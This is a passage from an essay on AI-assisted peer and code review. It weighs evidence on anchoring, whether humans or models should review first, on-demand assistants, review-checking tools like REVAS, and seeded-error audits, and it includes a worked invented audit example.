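Without such measurements, Farrag's results show only how much time a working fix would have to save compared with the time a false alarm wastes. If 10 of 100 submitted programs are buggy, asking for explanations and fixes produces about 2.0 more false alarms and 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. Ignoring the time needed to read the longer reviews, asking for them saves time overall if a false alarm wastes less than about 4.6 times as much time as a working fix saves. That may easily be true for a programmer who can run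 a ten-line function in seconds, but it may not be for a referee who needs a day of computing to rule out a false alarm.

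## Does it matter who reviews first?

People follow a model's advice less when they have to form their own judgement first, but nobody has shown that this order helps referees find more errors. There is even less support for the stronger claim that the way a review is delivered matters more than the quality of the model that wrote it.

A journal can show referees the model's critiques at the start, show them the critiques after they have submitted their reviews, let them consult the model on demand, or have the model comment only on what they have written. Most of the evidence on these arrangements comes from outside peer review.

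### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a machine's answer first may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to prevent this with 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, they tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified it correctly for three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds.

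When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it from the start picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the other three designs combined and 49% for people without AI. Those three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so answering first may be no better than waiting briefly.

Across all the meals, people scored 56% when they saw the suggestion immediately and 57% with the other three designs. These averages imply that when the suggestion was right, people scored about 72% if they saw it immediately and about 67% with the other designs. The three designs therefore kept people from following some bad advice but seem to have made them miss some good advice. Scores depended far more on whether the AI was right than on when people saw its suggestion.

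In two experiments with simulated criminal cases, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*) found that a wrong AI assessment of a defendant's guilt reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before rather than after giving their own judgement.

Professionals can be reluctant to change their answers once they have recorded them. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The second group changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. By the published percentages, they added about one in ten of the findings that the AI had flagged and they had left out. They were right to leave out many of these, because only about half of the AI's flags were correct.

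Radiologists who saw the AI's findings first were 91% accurate and those who answered first were 90% accurate, a difference too small for this experiment to detect reliably. Those who answered first took no longer, but found the AI less useful.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found the same reluctance in ten datasets, including medical diagnoses and judgements of fake reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer and was right, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Berger and colleagues propose asking a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice, to settle each disagreement. In their calculations, this raised accuracy by 4.45 percentage points compared with giving one person the AI's advice.

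An editor could use a similar rule for critiques that a referee rejects, but it would take more work. The second person had to settle 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given, so they did not test the procedure in a working clinic or journal.

Changing how advice is presented may change how much of it people accept without making them better judges of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Different displays changed how often people followed the AI's advice, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

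### Referee first, model's list second

A referee who has already written a review can add the model's critiques without withdrawing anything, which may be easier than reversing a diagnosis. As in the earlier formula, let h and m be the shares of the errors that the referee and the model each find alone. Let a be the share of the model's correct critiques that the referee accepts about errors they missed. If the errors are equally easy to find, the referee ends up with

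h + m(1 − h)a.

If a referee alone finds half the errors (h = 0.5), the model's list flags 42% of all errors (m = 0.42), and the referee then accepts 34% of the correct critiques they had missed (a = 0.34, the switching rate found by Berger and colleagues), the total caught is 57%. A referee who saw the list first and kept every correct critique would have to find 26% of the unflagged errors to match that. If the list did not reduce their searching at all, they would find half of the unflagged errors, for a total of 71%. Showing the list second is therefore safer if seeing it first would make referees search much less, but otherwise it wastes good critiques.

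The formula assumes that referees search as hard as before, but someone who expects a model's list may write a less thorough first review. The planned trial with 50 students, described earlier, would prevent this by concealing who will get the model's critiques until all first reviews are locked. A journal that gives every referee the list can't do the same, because referees will know it is coming.

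No published trial of paper or code review appears to have compared showing people the model's review first with showing it last and counted the errors they found. Tufano and colleagues advise showing it last, but no group in their experiment received it last. AAAI will use this order for its 2027 conference, although Biswas and colleagues say that the best way to combine the strengths of people and models needs further study. The student trial won't compare the two orders either, because no group will see the model's critiques first.

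The order of review is also hard to enforce. A journal can withhold its own model's review, but it can't stop a referee from asking a chatbot first. At ICML 2026, 14.8% of surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy admitted using a model to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the policy prohibited. Some respondents to the survey by Kim, Deng and colleagues recommended keeping ownership of a review by forming all judgements before using a model. That advice is sensible, but it is based on opinion rather than a test.

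### What developers preferred at WirelessCar

Giving people the model's review at the start can help them find their way around unfamiliar work. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) compared this with help on demand at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten employees each reviewed two real sets of code changes with an assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini. The assistant began one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, and in the other it answered only when asked. The researchers chose the on-demand design partly to avoid the narrowing of attention that Tufano and colleagues found.

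Most participants preferred the review upfront, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred help on demand for code they knew well, or when they wanted full control. One participant worried about becoming "a bit colored" by the model's suggestions and missing something else. The same person proposed getting a summary first, looking for problems alone, and only then asking the assistant whether there were any more. The study did not test this order.

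Another participant thought the upfront review would help most with colleagues who skim the code and approve it. Seeing the model's list first can't much reduce the searching of someone who barely searches, so a journal might reasonably show the list first to referees it expects to be careless. It would need some way of identifying them, though.

The study measured what WirelessCar's developers liked but not which faults they found. Preference is a poor substitute, because in the experiment with meals, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The developers' preferences are a good reason to offer summaries of unfamiliar code, but they don't show that it is safe to give reviewers a list of faults upfront.

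A model that responds only when asked leaves the person in charge of the search, but it helps only if they know what to ask. One WirelessCar participant suspected that vague questions had led to unhelpful answers. A referee who never thinks about how the authors split their data won't ask the model to check the split. The NeurIPS experiment, which logs every exchange with the model, may show whether guidance helps, but the area chairs' assessments may not show how many errors people found.

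### A model that reads only the review

A model can't draw a referee's attention to particular parts of a paper if it comments only on the referee's wording. The ICLR 2025 system came close to commenting only on wording, although it also read the paper. Chen and colleagues report that when one reviewer wrote that ICLR might not suit a submission, the system asked which aspects of the work didn't fit. The reviewers they studied welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that challenged their judgement.

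REVAS, the tool used for computational linguistics conferences, works without access to the paper. Reviewers can paste in the weaknesses they have listed, and the tool flags comments that are vague or hard to verify. In *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), ACL Rolling Review reports that the tool flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews in its March trial. The reviews improved after revision, but only as measured by REVAS itself.

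This arrangement carries little risk of narrowing a referee's search, but it can't reveal an error that the referee has missed. It might even weaken a valid criticism, because one of the habits REVAS checks for is asking authors for an extra experiment, and sometimes a paper needs one.

Reviewers need time to act on comments that arrive after they submit a review. Zou and Thakkar found that reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise, but most ICLR reviewers submitted only two or three days before the deadline. A conference that shows reviewers a model's list of faults after their first review should set an earlier deadline for that review.

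### Seeding errors to see whether people still search

An editor can't tell from an ordinary review whether the referee looked for errors beyond those the model listed. To test this, the editor can run a seeded-error audit, which means planting errors in papers and first running the model on them to learn which errors it flags.

In an invented audit, a journal plants 20 errors in ten papers, two in each, and the model flags ten of the errors. For each arrangement in the table, four referees read each paper, so there are 40 chances to detect flagged errors and 40 to detect unflagged ones.

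| Seeded errors | Referee alone | Model's list first | Referee first, then the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten flagged by the model | 16 of 40 (40%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Ten not flagged | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All 20 | 28 of 80 (35%) | 38 of 80 (48%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |

Referees who saw the list first found 80% of the flagged errors and 15% of the others. Referees who worked alone found 30% of the unflagged errors, so seeing the list first appears to have halved the detection rate for those errors. The editor needs this comparison because the gap between 80% and 15% could appear even if referees with the list kept searching. The list helps with the flagged half, and the unflagged errors may be harder for everyone to find.

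Showing the list first gives the best total for a single referee but the worst for a panel. If four referees find errors independently and the errors within each half are equally hard, the panel together finds about 16 of the 20 errors when they work alone, 15 when they see the list first, and 17 when they see it second. Referees who see the list first do very well on the ten flagged errors, but they mostly find the same ones, so extra referees add little to the total.

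This audit needs 120 reviews and is still too small to detect anything but a severe drop in how much referees search. The fall from 12 detections to six could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a fall from 30% to 15% would take about 120 opportunities for detection in each group instead of 40, and more if some papers are much harder than others or some referees much more careful. A journal could collect that many over several years, but the model would probably change in the meantime.

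The seeded errors also have to be findable. An audit can't measure a decline in detection if hardly any referee working alone catches the error, as happened with the flaw that only one of 79 reviewers identified. Authors would have to consent, and the journal would have to ensure that no seeded error counted against their paper or reached print. Referees who know about the audits may search harder, which would make the results less typical, though the extra scrutiny might be useful.

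Nobody appears to have tested regular audits as a safeguard, so a recommendation that every journal run them would go beyond the evidence.

### Stating what the model did not check

Readers can easily assume that anything a model's review doesn't mention is fine. A reviewer given only the paper in the classifier example could write at the top of its review that it did not have the script that splits the data, so it could not check whether the training and test sets overlap. The referee would then know to check that script.

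The nearest real example is REVAS, which checks reviews rather than papers. ACL Rolling Review lists which ten of its 17 reviewing guidelines the tool covers, and warns that a review without flags is "not necessarily amazing". It doesn't report whether the list and warning make reviewers look at the other seven.

General warnings may do little, since the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied had received one and still missed most of the hidden defects. A specific statement might work better because it gives the referee a task, but nobody seems to have tested this with referees.

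Software should compile the statement from a record of the files the model opened and the tests it ran, because a model's own account may be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that a model can open a file and still miss the bug in it, so the statement should list the files the model opened without implying that they are free of bugs.
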